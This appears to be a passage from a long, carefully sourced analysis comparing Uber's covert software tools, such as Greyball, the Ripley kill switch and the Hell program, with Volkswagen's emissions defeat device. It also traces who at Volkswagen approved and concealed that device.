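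The Portland Bureau of Transportation also surveyed 60 American agencies to find out how widespread the practice was. Of the 17 that replied, seven had suspected a ride-hailing company of using such software, and four said they had evidence of it. These answers are weak evidence because the agencies gave them within weeks of the *Times* story, and the bureau began its question by stating that Uber had used a program designed to block regulators. One agency reported only an impression that drivers took twice as long to arrive for undercover inspectors. The bureau did not publish which agencies gave which answers, so the survey adds no places to the list.

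### Wrong identifications

Every signal Uber used also fits people who are not officials. Many people live or work near a city office, and anyone short of money may buy the cheapest phone in the store.

To see how quickly such errors add up, suppose that 20,000 people in a city have the app and 20 of them are inspectors. A signal that flags every inspector and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 200 ordinary people, so only one in 11 flagged users would be an inspector. If Uber also required a second signal, equally accurate and independent of the first, it would flag only about two ordinary people along with the 20 inspectors. This may be why Uber combined so many signals and had employees search for people online. Real signals are rarely independent, though, and each would miss some inspectors.

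The only published count is from Portland, where 16 of the 17 tagged accounts belonged to officials. The remaining account may have belonged to an ordinary rider, or to an official whom Uber could not identify later. Even if it was a mistake, one error in 17 is weak evidence of the error rate in other cities, where employees made their own judgments. A geofence was certain to cause errors, because everyone who opened the app inside it would see the fake view, including people who lived next to the police station.

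Uber had little reason to worry about such errors. In Brussels, each car that the authorities impounded cost the company €6,000, whereas wrongly refusing a customer cost it a fare. The customer would see no available cars, or cars that never came, and would not know to complain about being blocked. This helps explain why nobody has a reliable error rate.

### Recognizing a test and recognizing a tester

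Volkswagen's diesel software detected test conditions regardless of who was running the test, so it worked against any laboratory in the world that followed a published cycle, without anyone at Volkswagen having to act. It failed when someone measured the same car on an ordinary road. Greyball instead identified individual officials. Uber employees had to find them in each city, and an inspector with a new phone and an unfamiliar payment card might escape detection. But Greyball could deceive a tagged inspector on any street at any hour, so making the test more realistic would not have helped. An inspector could have exposed it by comparing screens with an untagged rider standing in the same spot.

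## Uber's other covert tools under Travis Kalanick

Greyball protected Uber's drivers on the street. When officials went to the company's offices looking for evidence that it was breaking transport or tax laws, Uber staff in San Francisco remotely cut off the computers in those offices. In the same years, Uber reportedly hid a feature of its iPhone app from Apple and tracked the drivers of its American rival Lyft. It also gave staff a live map of its riders.

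### The kill switch

Bloomberg revealed the office tool, code-named Ripley, in January 2018, and Uber confirmed it the same day. A company spokeswoman said that headquarters had been able to remotely lock computers and smartphones and change passwords, but that the tool was no longer in use, according to *Uber used tech tool to shield data from police outside US* (2018). Employees had named it after the heroine of the *Alien* films, who proposes to "nuke the entire site from orbit" (International Business Times, *Uber Ripley Program*).

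Uber's Ripley tool blocked office laptops from reaching the remote servers where the company kept its files. The laptops could not even retrieve email, so investigators could still seize them but would find little on them.

Uber had to cut access before anyone copied the files. According to a Washington Post report on the leaked Uber Files, reprinted in the Sun Journal, staff greeted the officials, tried to get them to wait in a room without computers until a lawyer arrived, and called San Francisco, where someone would respond even at 2 a.m. Uber also gave its European employees a Dawn Raid Manual with 66 bullet points, including "Never leave the Regulators alone." Former employees said that Uber controlled the switch from San Francisco and Denmark so that the police could not force local staff to override it or accuse them of obstruction.

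The leaked messages, published in July 2022, record some of the orders:

- **Paris, November 2014.** "Please kill access now," wrote Zac de Kievit, a European legal executive at Uber, copying in Kalanick and the general counsel. Uber cut access 13 minutes after the request.
- **Amsterdam, April 2015.** Kalanick himself wrote, "Please hit the kill switch ASAP," and added that access "must be shut down in AMS". An executive assistant whose laptop went blank had no idea why.
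- **Paris, July 2015.** The switch missed Gore-Coty's laptop, and officials began to browse it. De Kievit suggested giving them the computer while "in the background we cut access".

Bloomberg had reported that Uber used Ripley between spring 2015 and late 2016, but the first Paris message dates the practice to several months earlier. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which coordinated reporting on the files, found that Uber had used the switch during raids in France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Romania, Hungary and India. Bloomberg also listed Hong Kong and Montreal.

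Remote locking is an ordinary security measure that many companies use when an employee loses a laptop. According to the Daily Sabah (2018), some Uber employees also thought it was justified when the police came without a warrant or a specific enough request, while others felt it hindered legitimate investigations. That justification does not cover every raid, since International Business Times describes officials who reportedly had a warrant for evidence of tax violations and left with nothing. Former employees told the Post that Uber generally handed over specific documents when investigators asked for them later, and Bloomberg reported one case in which it did so after a second warrant. A Dutch lawyer told the Post that once a raid has begun and officials have asked for copies of records, a company may no longer make those records inaccessible.

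Kalanick's spokeswoman, Devon Spurgeon, replied that the tools deleted no data, that Uber's legal and regulatory departments had approved every use, and that Kalanick "did not create, direct or oversee these systems". This is compatible with the Amsterdam email if Kalanick ordered the use of a system that others had built. Spurgeon also denied that he had taken part in any activity that may have obstructed justice. This is harder to accept, because on the day of the email de Kievit told Uber's leaders that Dutch authorities had arrested him and were charging him with obstruction. A Dutch prosecutor later said that a case against an Uber employee arrested that month had ended in a settlement. Spurgeon also questioned whether the documents were authentic, because ICIJ had refused to let her review them. Uber, however, told reporters that such software "should never have been used to thwart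 legitimate regulatory actions".

Uber built a prototype of a more deceptive version, a false login screen, but never used it, according to International Business Times. An investigator can at least tell when someone has locked a computer, but a fake login screen, like Greyball's ghost cars, would have concealed that too.

### Hiding a feature from Apple

Uber's iPhone app had a feature that broke Apple's rules, and the company reportedly hid it in certain locations. The main account is The New Daily's *Uber chief executive Travis Kalanick plays with fire* (2017), a reprint of a New York Times profile by Mike Isaac.

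The feature began as a response to fraud. In 2014, some Uber drivers in China were buying stolen, erased iPhones, opening dozens of rider accounts on them, and accepting the rides they ordered from those accounts. Uber paid bonuses for taking more rides, so the fake trips were profitable. Uber's engineers began fingerprinting iPhones, which meant giving each phone a lasting identity that Uber could recognize even after someone had wiped it. Apple prohibited fingerprinting. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, believed that wiping an iPhone should remove every trace of the owner's identity.

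Kalanick told his engineers to draw a geofence around Apple's headquarters in Cupertino, California, according to the profile. Uber then hid the fingerprinting code from anyone inside the boundary, including Apple's employees. Apple engineers working elsewhere discovered it. Cook called Kalanick to a meeting and threatened to remove Uber from the App Store, which would have cut the company off from millions of customers, and Kalanick gave in.

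Of all Uber's tools, the geofence most resembles Volkswagen's defeat devices. The engine software used the distance a car had covered as a sign that it was being tested, and Uber's app used a phone's location as a sign that the app was being reviewed. Both hid forbidden behavior only where the company expected examiners to look, so both failed when someone looked elsewhere. The geofence was much cruder than Volkswagen's test profiles, because a reviewer could defeat it by working from another office.

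The technology writer John Gruber suggested a more specific purpose for the geofence. Apple reserves some functions of the iPhone's operating system for its own software, and its reviewers can detect an app that calls them. Gruber (2017) guessed that the geofence kept Uber's app from calling these functions during review, on the assumption that all the reviewers worked in Cupertino. Will Strafach, a security researcher, then examined a 2014 build of the app and found that it used such functions to read the phone's serial number. His finding confirms the fingerprinting but not the geofence. The only public evidence for the geofence is the Times profile, many of whose sources asked to remain anonymous. Apple declined to comment on the meeting.

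Early readers took the story to mean that Uber had followed people after they deleted the app. The Times first wrote that Uber was "tracking" iPhones and later changed this to "identifying and tagging", as IAPP's *NYTs silently corrects Uber story, but company still faces privacy outrage* shows by comparing the two versions. Uber denied tracking people this way and described fingerprinting as a defense against fraud, according to Lui (2017), in *Uber Denies Tracking Users Who Have Deleted the Ride-Hailing App*. It said it still used a form of fingerprinting, modified to meet Apple's demands, as BGR reported. Gruber's reading supports Uber's denial, since a fingerprint is useful only when someone reinstalls the app, and recognizing a reinstall was enough to catch fraudulent drivers.

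### Following Lyft's drivers

In April 2017, the technology publication The Information reported that Uber had run a program called Hell from 2014 to early 2016. According to Engadget's *Uber's 'Hell' program tracked and targeted Lyft drivers* (2017), Uber created fake Lyft rider accounts and exploited a weakness in Lyft's system to track Lyft's drivers.

Hell's main purpose was to find people who drove for both Uber and Lyft. BrainStation's *One Hell of a Controversy* explains that Uber reportedly sent these drivers a steady supply of rides so that they had no time left for Lyft. If so, Hell also affected Uber's other drivers, who would otherwise have received those rides. Uber denied that it gave some drivers priority.

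A former Lyft driver sued under the Federal Wiretap Act. According to the suit, Lyft had about 315,000 drivers in 2016, and 60 percent of them had also worked for Uber, ITPro's *Ex-Lyft driver claims Uber's Hell project violated privacy laws* reports. About 189,000 drivers would therefore have been potential targets for the extra rides, and the program could also have tracked the other 126,000 or so, who had not worked for Uber. In September 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FBI was investigating whether Uber had illegally interfered with its competitors, with a focus on Hell, according to Fortune's *Uber Is Facing an FBI Investigation Over Software Tracking Lyft Drivers* (2017).

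Uber kept its Hell program secret from most of its staff. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Uber used secret program to track Lyft drivers* reports that Kalanick was among the small group who knew, and notes that the original story relied on one anonymous source. City managers received the data without learning how Uber had obtained it, so they could use it but could not object to the method.

### Surfcam and the collection of rivals' data

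Uber used Surfcam to gather data on Grab, its competitor in Singapore. Bloomberg first reported on the tool in 2017, and the Australian television program *Four Corners* later reported that Uber had also used it against GoCatch, an Australian start-up, to lure away its drivers. According to Verdict, one employee in Uber's Sydney office developed Surfcam on his own authority by modifying widely available scraping software, which collects data from websites automatically.

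Uber rejected the label "spyware". In Threatpost's *Uber Deployed ‘Surfcam Spyware’ in Australia to Crush the Competition*, a spokeswoman said the employee "didn't even know how to code" and had adapted a script from the internet to crawl publicly available pages. She said she could not see how Surfcam would have obtained drivers' personal data unless those pages were leaking it. By her account, Surfcam was an improvised tool rather than a project of Uber's leadership.

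Uber's Marketplace Analytics team ran a larger, organized program of automated systems that constantly gathered information on ride-hailing companies around the world and amassed millions of records, according to Gizmodo's *Uber’s Massive Scraping Program Collected Data About Competitors Around The World*, which drew on three people familiar with the work, court testimony and internal documents. Uber sometimes added physical surveillance. It stopped the scraping in September 2017, when it faced mounting lawsuits and several federal investigations.

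Some of Uber's competitive research was more conventional. The company bought anonymized data on Lyft receipts from the analytics firm Slice Intelligence, which had collected the receipts from the inboxes of people using its email service, Unroll.me. The New Daily notes that Lyft also had a competitive intelligence team.

### The live map of riders

Uber called its real-time map of cars and waiting customers "God View" or "Heaven"; "Hell" was a play on "Heaven". Two former employees told BuzzFeed that corporate staff had wide access to the map, although neither had seen anyone misuse it, according to Engadget's *Uber looking into violations of its 'God View' customer-tracking app* (2014). Motherboard noticed a photograph on Uber's Facebook page that seems to show staff viewing the map at a company dinner in Boston.

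Uber's God View tool became a scandal in November 2014 because Josh Mohrer, the general manager in New York, had tracked the BuzzFeed reporter Johana Bhuiyan and looked at records of her earlier trips without her permission. He told her he had been tracking her when she arrived at his office.

New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, investigated Uber for 14 months. According to BuzzFeed News, the settlement required Uber to encrypt location data and limit access to designated employees with a legitimate business purpose. Uber told Schneiderman's office that it had removed riders' personal details from the map and begun auditing employees' access. It also paid $20,000 for reporting a 2014 breach of drivers' data too late, but the settlement imposed no fine for tracking riders.

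A later federal case casts doubt on the promise of auditing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2017), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Uber built an automated system in December 2014 to monitor employees' access, abandoned it within a year, and then rarely checked what employees were looking at for more than nine months. VentureBeat reported that Uber had stopped following up on the system's alerts by August 2015. The New York settlement of January 2016 therefore seems to fall within the period when, by the FTC's account, Uber was hardly monitoring anyone. Uber settled the FTC case too, and accepted 20 years of independent privacy audits.

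In late 2016, a lawsuit by former employee Ward Spangenberg led to new reports of staff looking up customers' trips. Uber disputed that every employee had access to the data but acknowledged firing about 10 people for breaking its rules, according to Fortune (2016).

### How far the pattern extends

The tools differed in their targets, and also in how many people at Uber knew about them.

| Tool | Main target | Period | Knowledge inside Uber | Evidence |
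|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch, or Ripley | Regulators and police | 2014 to 2016 | Lawyers, managers and IT staff; a raid manual went to European employees | Leaked messages and Uber's confirmation |
| Hidden iPhone fingerprinting | Apple, a business partner | From 2014 | Kalanick and some engineers; the full circle is unknown | Press interviews; a researcher confirmed only the fingerprinting |
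| Hell | Lyft, a competitor | 2014 to early 2016 | Kalanick and a small group | One anonymous source |
| Surfcam | Grab and GoCatch, competitors | Reported in 2017 | One employee wrote it; the rest is unclear | Press reports; Uber admits a simple script |
| God View, or Heaven | Users | Public from 2014; Uber says it ended in 2017 | Widely known | Settlement with New York |

Some of these examples do not support the idea that Uber routinely built covert software. God View did not mislead anyone about what it was, and the harm came from employees who used it without good reason. Scraping public websites is a common business practice. Journalists also looked for Uber's discreditable tools and had no reason to list its ordinary ones, so the reported tools are not a representative sample.

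The evidence is much stronger for a narrower claim, that Uber repeatedly used software to control what people with power over it could see. It used Greyball against inspectors, the kill switch against investigators and, if the Times was right, a geofence around Apple's Cupertino headquarters against Apple. The methods overlapped, since Uber also drew geofences around police stations. In 2014 Gore-Coty told staff that Uber had compiled its tactics "to fight enforcement" in a "very good playbook", according to ICIJ. The New Daily reports that in some places Uber told employees to write scripts that voted for the company automatically in city government surveys.

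In Brussels, Uber combined several of these methods in one operation. In January 2015 it received a tip that the authorities were recruiting "mystery shoppers" to order rides so that officers could impound the cars. According to the Post, Uber had its own employees sign up as mystery shoppers, blocked new accounts from ordering cars, and used a geofence to screen requests in the area. If a request looked suspicious, staff were told to advise drivers to circle or claim to be stuck in traffic. Employees planned to follow the results live on Heaven, the map other staff used to look up riders.

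## The innocent explanations given for the software

Volkswagen's engineers called their test-recognition software the "acoustic function". Audi had first developed the function to address engine noise, but noise explained only a small part of what Volkswagen's software did. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, answered the Greyball story with a list of ordinary uses for the tool. Most of that list was probably true. Uber did use Greyball to protect drivers, for example.

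### From engine noise to engine protection

The acoustic function was named for the clatter of a cold diesel, which Audi had removed with pilot injection. The Maryland Department of the Environment alleged that the software switched pilot injection off during an emissions test. The name referred only to the quieter engine that customers did get on the road, not to the switching.

Reducing noise could not have legally justified the switching, because American and European rules make an exception for protecting the engine but not for comfort. When the German authorities later examined the function, Audi argued that it protected the engine.

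*Gutachten zur Bewertung der "AUDI-Akustikfunktion"* (2017), an outside expert's report for Germany's vehicle authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, examines this argument for Audi's V6 diesels from model years 2004 to 2008. The function switched on only if the coolant, oil and fuel were all between 18 and 33 °C when the engine started. Audi said these temperatures were physical quantities unrelated to any test cycle. Laboratories must bring a car to between 20 and 30 °C before the European test, and the expert thought the function's slightly wider range allowed for measurement error. A car parked outside on a winter night would be too cold to trigger the function, and a car restarted after a short stop would be too hot.

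Audi also stressed that it used no timer to switch the function off, only a counter set to between 25,000 and 32,000 engine revolutions. The expert replied that the test fixes the car's speed at every moment and the gear is known, so engineers can calculate in advance how many revolutions the test takes. The test lasts 1,180 seconds, so Audi's settings correspond to an average of about 1,270 to 1,630 revolutions per minute, which is plausible for a large diesel driven gently.

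Audi gave four reasons for needing the function, only one of which concerned noise:

| Audi's reason | The expert's answer |
|---|---|
| A new ceramic glow plug, which shortened the wait before starting, had mechanical problems | Rejected. Audi knew this before production and could have delayed the launch or kept the proven steel plug |
| The new piezo fuel injectors ticked audibly | Rejected. Audi could have used conventional injectors |
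| Too much recirculated exhaust made combustion unstable | Accepted with reservations. The effect is real, but Audi could have cleaned the exhaust another way or tolerated a rougher engine |
| Recirculated exhaust left deposits on engine parts | Rejected. Audi had earlier claimed this problem for lower temperatures, and now claimed it for starts at up to 33 °C |

The expert concluded that the function was test recognition and that Audi had not shown that the engine needed protection. The authority had measured two cars with the function on and off. Both emitted more NOx with it off, but the Audi A8 still met the European limit, while the Volkswagen Touareg exceeded it. In the expert's view, the function was an illegal defeat device only in cars that needed it to meet the limit, so it could have been legal in the A8 and illegal in the Touareg.

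### The email of May 17, 2006

Volkswagen adopted both the concept and its name. According to an expert's statement to an inquiry by the Bundestag, the German parliament, the developers of the engine software also called the defeat device in Volkswagen's EA 189 engine the acoustic function. As Volkswagen extended the function to exhaust gas recirculation and urea, the name described less of what the software did.

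The Department of Justice quotes a 2006 email in which an engineer warned colleagues that the "acoustic function", as the software was officially called, was pure cycle-beating that Volkswagen could not use "like this". That phrase can be read as an objection to cheating or to a version so crude that it ran on nearly every drive. Either way, the engineer knew what the function did and expected colleagues to understand "cycle-beating" without an explanation.

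The harmless name let engineers order, calibrate and discuss the function without writing in every document that it detected emissions tests. It also gave them an explanation to offer later. Reuters' *How VW culture contributed to emissions scandal* (2021) reports that at a trial in Braunschweig in September 2021, Hanno Jelden, who prosecutors said had been in charge of developing the software, insisted that it "really was developed to improve the acoustics". Jelden said he had never kept the function secret and called the process for approving it a "huge mistake". His account fits the function's origin at Audi but does not explain why Volkswagen later added curves that followed government tests. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that the court convicted Jelden of aggravated fraud in May 2025 and sentenced him to two years and seven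 months.

If Volkswagen had believed in the acoustic explanation, it could have listed the function in its American applications, which had room for this kind of justification. At a meeting in October 2006, CARB's staff asked several times for more detail on auxiliary emission control devices, and Volkswagen promised a fuller description by the following spring. According to Maryland, Volkswagen argued instead at the follow-up meeting in March 2007 that the official tests already covered normal driving. If CARB had accepted this, the controls would not have had to work outside the tests. A CARB official, Duc Nguyen, replied that the agency expected them to work there as well, and Volkswagen's own report of the meeting recorded that the company agreed.

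### The 2014 update

Carmakers routinely update engine software, so Volkswagen could conveniently use an update to change its defeat device in cars it had already sold. An update in about 2014 added the steering check. Volkswagen admitted in its guilty plea that employees had falsely told regulators and customers this update was meant to improve the cars.

Maryland's complaint quotes the explanations Volkswagen gave for recalls it announced between late 2014 and March 2015, while regulators were asking why the cars polluted so much on the road. Volkswagen told CARB and the EPA that the first recall was "pro-active" and an "upgrade". It cited a more accurate model of the soot filter and a catalyst that could hold more ammonia, the substance that breaks down NOx. Letters to owners said the new software would ensure that emissions were "optimized and operating efficiently" and might stop a warning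 light from coming on unnecessarily. They also mentioned Volkswagen's "ongoing commitment to our environment".

This was partly true, since the recalls were meant to increase exhaust gas recirculation and urea dosing in normal driving, which would have made the cars somewhat cleaner. But according to Maryland, Volkswagen itself estimated that the older cars would still emit ten times the legal limit and the newer ones five times. Volkswagen did not tell owners this, or that their cars would use more fuel or urea. It told the EPA that the change would not affect the older cars' fuel economy.

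Volkswagen also used a real change in the rules as cover. From September 2014, the EPA let manufacturers schedule urea refills separately from regular services. Volkswagen then raised the urea dosing in model year 2015 cars that were waiting in American ports with the defeat device installed, before regulators or customers could get hold of them. In its applications, it changed the refill interval from 10,000 miles to "approximately 10,000 miles". It said that only aggressive drivers would need to refill sooner, but estimated internally that 20 percent of owners would. These owners would notice, because a car with an empty urea tank cannot start.

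### Sullivan's defense of Greyball

On March 8, 2017, five days after the *Times* story, Sullivan listed five purposes for which Uber had used the technology:

- letting employees test new features
- marketing promotions
- preventing fraud
- protecting Uber's "partners", meaning its drivers, from physical harm
- deterring riders who used the app in violation of its terms of service

The claim about drivers has the best support, from both the employees who spoke to the *Times* and the leaked files. The claims about promotions and testing are plausible because the tool could show any chosen user a different map. There is less public evidence that Uber used Greyball against fraud, but the fake trips in China showed that the company had a fraud problem.

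Only the fifth purpose could cover inspectors. Uber could say that an officer who hailed a car to gather evidence, rather than to get a ride, was violating its terms. Sullivan's list did not mention officials, but in the next paragraph he said that Uber was now prohibiting the tool's use "to target action by local regulators". This was close to an admission, since a company has little reason to ban something it has never done.

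Sullivan gave no figures for how often Uber used the tool for each purpose. In Portland, nearly all the tagged accounts belonged to officials, so the harmless uses explain almost none of the tagging there. His list of uses probably described the technology accurately, but it did not answer the accusation against Uber.

The real uses also made Greyball easier to extend. Volkswagen's engineers had to add test profiles and settings to make the acoustic function do more, and each addition left a trace in the software. Uber employees already had a tool for hiding cars from attackers, so they needed only a new reason to tag someone. The *Times* did not report whether the lawyers who approved Greyball considered each use separately. A lawyer could reasonably approve a tool that hid drivers from violent taxi drivers, and colleagues could then treat that approval as covering its use on inspectors.

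### Why several real uses are harder to expose

Volkswagen put a false label on software that, by the time it reached American cars, served mainly to beat tests, whereas Uber accurately labeled a tool that had several purposes, including deceiving officials. Volkswagen's false label is easier to expose once someone examines the software. The German expert could compare Audi's reasons with the temperature settings and the revolution counter, and Contag and colleagues could find the test profiles without relying on the function's name.

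*10 years of Dieselgate*, a talk by Domke, an engineer who analyzed dozens of engine control programs, and Burger, a court expert, describes how hard it is to document software "that was never meant to be understood by the public". The suspicious logic Domke found turned out to be a defeat device in the courts' view "more often than not", which implies that some of it did not.

An expert would have learned much less from reading Greyball's code than from reading Volkswagen's. The code might have shown only a tag that changed a user's map, and Uber could truthfully have said that it used such tags for promotions. To find the deception, an investigator would need the list of tagged accounts and the reasons for tagging them, both of which Uber held. A prosecutor would also have to show who chose a particular target and why, whereas Volkswagen's function for recognizing a government test was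 itself evidence of intent.

The outcomes do not prove this, because the law differed too. Volkswagen pleaded guilty under laws that ban defeat devices by name, whereas Portland did not expressly ban companies from blocking officials until the spring of 2015, after Uber had already blocked them. Prosecution can also be slow despite a false label. A fifth criminal trial over Volkswagen's software, with six defendants, reached the court in Braunschweig more than eleven years after the scandal broke, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026).

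In late 2016, Volkswagen confirmed that some Audis had another program that could distort emissions tests, and hinted that it was a driver's aid, according to The Truth About Cars' *VW Admits Audi Software 'Distorts Emissions'* (2016). Many diesels also have a "thermal window", which reduces exhaust gas recirculation outside a certain temperature range, supposedly to prevent deposits. A thermal window can work the same way on the road and on rollers, so a buyer who alleges deception cannot simply point to software that recognizes a test. In LG Aschaffenburg's *Sittenwidriges Verhalten, Abschalteinrichtung, Thermofenster* (2025), a Bavarian regional court dismissed a buyer's claim in such a case. The judgment illustrates how a plausible engineering reason can help a carmaker, though a single case is weak evidence.

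### What insiders knew

Cover stories might also deceive the people who build and run the software. An engineer who believes that a function reduces noise has no reason to object to it. The documents contain little evidence that the people closest to Volkswagen's software were deceived in this way.

Audi staff used blunt language among themselves. Green Car Reports cites emails obtained by the newspaper *Handelsblatt* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk. In January 2008 one Audi engineer wrote, "We won't make it without a few dirty tricks," and in other emails managers and engineers discussed "defeat devices" and "cycle beating". That month, according to a US charge quoted by carsales, engineers who had helped design Audi's urea dosing sent senior managers a presentation warning that the dosing was cycle beating and "highly problematic in the US".

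Volkswagen's employees also had the legal definition of a defeat device. In November 2006, Leonard Kata, who managed emissions certification at the American subsidiary, emailed managers at Volkswagen and Audi an example in which exhaust gas recirculation worked adequately in the test cycle but not outside it. The email, which Maryland quotes, shows that managers in Germany had a clear description of the offense while their engineers were building the software, but it does not show that Kata knew about the software. In July 2012, engineers explained the software's real function to two more supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used.

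The explanations probably worked better on people further removed from the software. Dealers received the same misleading recall notices as owners, and a mechanic who installed an "upgrade" could not easily have discovered the steering check. The four defendants at the Braunschweig trial either denied knowing about the manipulation or said they had informed their superiors, and the court convicted all of them.

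Uber employees who tagged inspectors could hardly have been deceived about the target, because their job was to identify inspectors. The list of legitimate uses could only make the work seem more acceptable. Volkswagen eventually came to see even "acoustic function," its harmless name for the software, as dangerous. Maryland alleged that the company ordered references to the acoustic function removed from the control unit's documentation.

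## How far up the decisions went

Volkswagen has admitted that successive heads of its engine development department approved or concealed the defeat device, but not that its Management Board did. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until September 2015, denies any criminal responsibility, and his poor health stopped his trial before a verdict. The New York Times reported that Uber's legal department approved Greyball, but no court has ruled on who approved it.

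Apart from Volkswagen's guilty plea, the best evidence is a court verdict, because the judges have heard both sides. In Germany, a verdict becomes final only after any appeal. An indictment contains what prosecutors say they can prove. A press report is only as reliable as its sources, and a denial deserves more weight when nobody has yet had to prove the accusation.

### Who counts as a supervisor

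The plea attributes the fraud to "Supervisors A-F" and other employees. The Department of Justice defined "supervisors" as senior employees below the Management Board, for that document only and unless otherwise indicated. Four of the six ran the same department at different times.

| Supervisor | Post | Period |
|---|---|---|
| B | Head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand | May 2005 to April 2007 |
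| C | The same post | May 2007 to March 2011 |
| A | The same post until July 2013; engine development for the whole group from October 2012; all development for the brand from July 2013 | October 2011 to September 2015 |
| D | Head of engine development for the brand | From October 2013 |
| E | Senior manager for quality and product safety | 2007 to October 2014 |
| F | Manager within the brand's engine development department | 2003 to December 2012 |

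Some of these people were very senior. Supervisor A, the Volkswagen brand's head of development, had about 10,000 employees under him. When US prosecutors indicted Heinz-Jakob Neusser in January 2017, they listed the same posts and dates for him and said he also sat on the brand's management board. That board ranked below the group's Management Board, so the definition still covered him.

The plea does not clear the Management Board. The Department of Justice noted that the statement of facts left out some of what the department and Volkswagen knew, and that its investigation of individuals was continuing. The calculation of the fine also leaves open what the group's leaders knew, because it concerns the leaders of a unit. Prosecutors added five points to Volkswagen's culpability score because the offense took place in a unit with at least 5,000 employees, where someone among the "high-level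 personnel of the unit" took part in it, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. Volkswagen did not accept this analysis but agreed not to contest it.

The plea also binds only Volkswagen, so the company's promise not to contradict the agreed facts does not cover what employees say in their own cases. Former managers could therefore dispute Volkswagen's US admissions in a German court.

### The engine department's decisions

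Supervisor F authorized engineers to use the defeat device throughout 2006, although some employees doubted it was proper. That fall, lower-level engineers objected, with the support of their own supervisors, and took the matter to the department head, Supervisor B. At a meeting around November, employees explained to B what the device was for and how it worked. B decided to continue with it and told those present, "in sum and substance", not to get caught.

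That legal phrase means the Department of Justice was paraphrasing, so B's exact words are not public. Even so, an instruction not to get caught makes sense only if B understood that regulators would object. B also gave it right after a briefing on the device, so a misunderstanding is unlikely. The engineers had raised a legal concern, as a company would want them to, and B rejected it.

B left the post the following spring, before Volkswagen had sold any of the cars in the United States. Technical problems in 2007 caused new disagreements in the team responsible for meeting US emissions standards. Supervisor C, the new head, chaired a contentious meeting about them on October 5, 2007, and authorized F's team to proceed. C knew that the cars could pass the American tests only with the defeat device. Six weeks later, C emailed F and others three photographs of himself with California's governor,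 taken at an event where he promoted the cars as "green diesel".

C's decision matters as much as B's because C could have stopped the project much more easily than any of his successors. The first cars were from model year 2009, so C had no customers to compensate and no false certificates to explain. US prosecutors indicted Jens Hadler along with Neusser, and the post and dates they gave for Hadler match C's.

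In July 2012, two supervisors, A and E, told engineers to destroy the document explaining the software. The engineers had briefed them separately about the failing parts, and both men understood the software's purpose. The device was by then several years old, so their decision was to hide an existing fraud, not to approve the device. E worked in quality management, so knowledge of the device had by then spread beyond engine development.

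Some employees again expressed concern, this time about extending the defeat device with the steering-wheel check, and asked more senior supervisors in engine development to approve the change. Engineers took the question to Supervisor A, who by then was in charge of engine development for the whole group, and he authorized the check in about April 2013. This is the clearest case in the plea of a senior manager approving a specific proposal from below. By asking him to decide, the engineers made sure that they were not solely responsible for the change.

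The department changed heads three times without dropping the device, so one dishonest manager cannot explain its continued use. Each new head had less to lose personally by reporting the device than the person who had introduced it, but the company had more to lose each year as it sold more cars.

### The decision to keep hiding it

In March 2014, Volkswagen employees learned that researchers had measured far higher NOx emissions from the company's cars on the road than in the laboratory. Engineers formed a task force to answer regulators' questions. Supervisors A, D and E, among others, decided to conceal the defeat device while appearing to cooperate.

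On April 28, members of the task force gave E a presentation that included the fines Volkswagen could face for each car if regulators discovered the device. On May 21, an employee emailed D about a meeting with A on the American emissions problem, where people had raised the risks and the company's options. D replied that he was in "direct touch" with the group's head of Quality Management and asked the employee to treat the issue confidentially. The head of Quality Management had therefore heard about the emissions problem by then, though D's reply does not establish that he knew its cause.

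The concealment continued until August 2015. On August 18, A and D approved a script that kept the device hidden for a meeting with the California regulators the next day, but an employee disobeyed the script. Two weeks later, D admitted to regulators that the device existed, while giving them the false impression that he had only just learned of it.

Some of the evidence about who else knew is gone. On the day of D's admission, A asked D's assistant to find a hard drive in D's office that held supervisors' emails, including A's own. A later asked his own assistant to throw the drive away. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of them after an in-house lawyer hinted that they should do so before an order to preserve records took effect. On September 15, the same lawyer told 30 to 40 employees to keep new data on USB drives and to save only final versions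 on the company's system, and only if "necessary". Volkswagen later recovered many of the deleted files but not all of them, so the lack of an incriminating email to a board member is weak evidence that nobody sent one.

### What Winterkorn knew

The case against Winterkorn depends mainly on two memos from 2014 and one meeting in 2015. Volkswagen gave its version of all three in March 2016, while defending itself against shareholders who said it had informed the market too late.

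Staff prepared the first memo for Winterkorn on May 23, 2014, two days after D's email about confidentiality. Volkswagen said the memo was part of a large bundle of weekend mail and that no record showed whether he had read it. According to the German newspaper Bild am Sonntag, the memo warned that Volkswagen could not thoroughly explain the high emissions to the authorities, who would probably check the engine software for a function that recognized tests. The memo would not have told Winterkorn for certain that the cars had such a function, but if he read it, he had an obvious reason to ask why the company could not explain its own emissions.

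The second memo, from November 14, 2014, put the cost of the diesel problem in North America at about €20 million. Volkswagen cited this figure as a sign that management saw the issue as one product problem among many, which is plausible for a company with annual revenue of around €200 billion. But prosecutors in Braunschweig, whose courts cover Volkswagen's headquarters, alleged that Winterkorn had approved a €23 million software update knowing that it would only hide the real cause.

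The meeting took place on July 27, 2015, after US regulators had threatened not to certify the 2016 cars. The Department of Justice wrote in the plea only that employees made a presentation to supervisors, and that A and D were present "among others". Volkswagen had already said that Winterkorn and Herbert Diess, the newly appointed head of the Volkswagen brand, were there. The company described the diesel issue as a side topic at a regular meeting on product defects. It said it could not tell whether those present understood that the software broke American law. It also said that Winterkorn had asked for further clarification.

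US prosecutors gave a different account in an indictment unsealed on May 3, 2018. They alleged that the presentation clearly showed Winterkorn how Volkswagen was deceiving the regulators, including what employees had and had not disclosed, and that he agreed to continue the deception. They charged him with conspiracy and wire fraud. Both accounts are consistent with A and D approving the misleading script three weeks after the meeting, since they might have done so on Winterkorn's authority or to keep the truth from him as well.

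After a long investigation by the company's lawyers, Volkswagen's Supervisory Board concluded in 2021 that Winterkorn had breached his duty of care by failing to clarify the matter promptly and fully after the July meeting. This finding of carelessness does not establish that he knew about the fraud.

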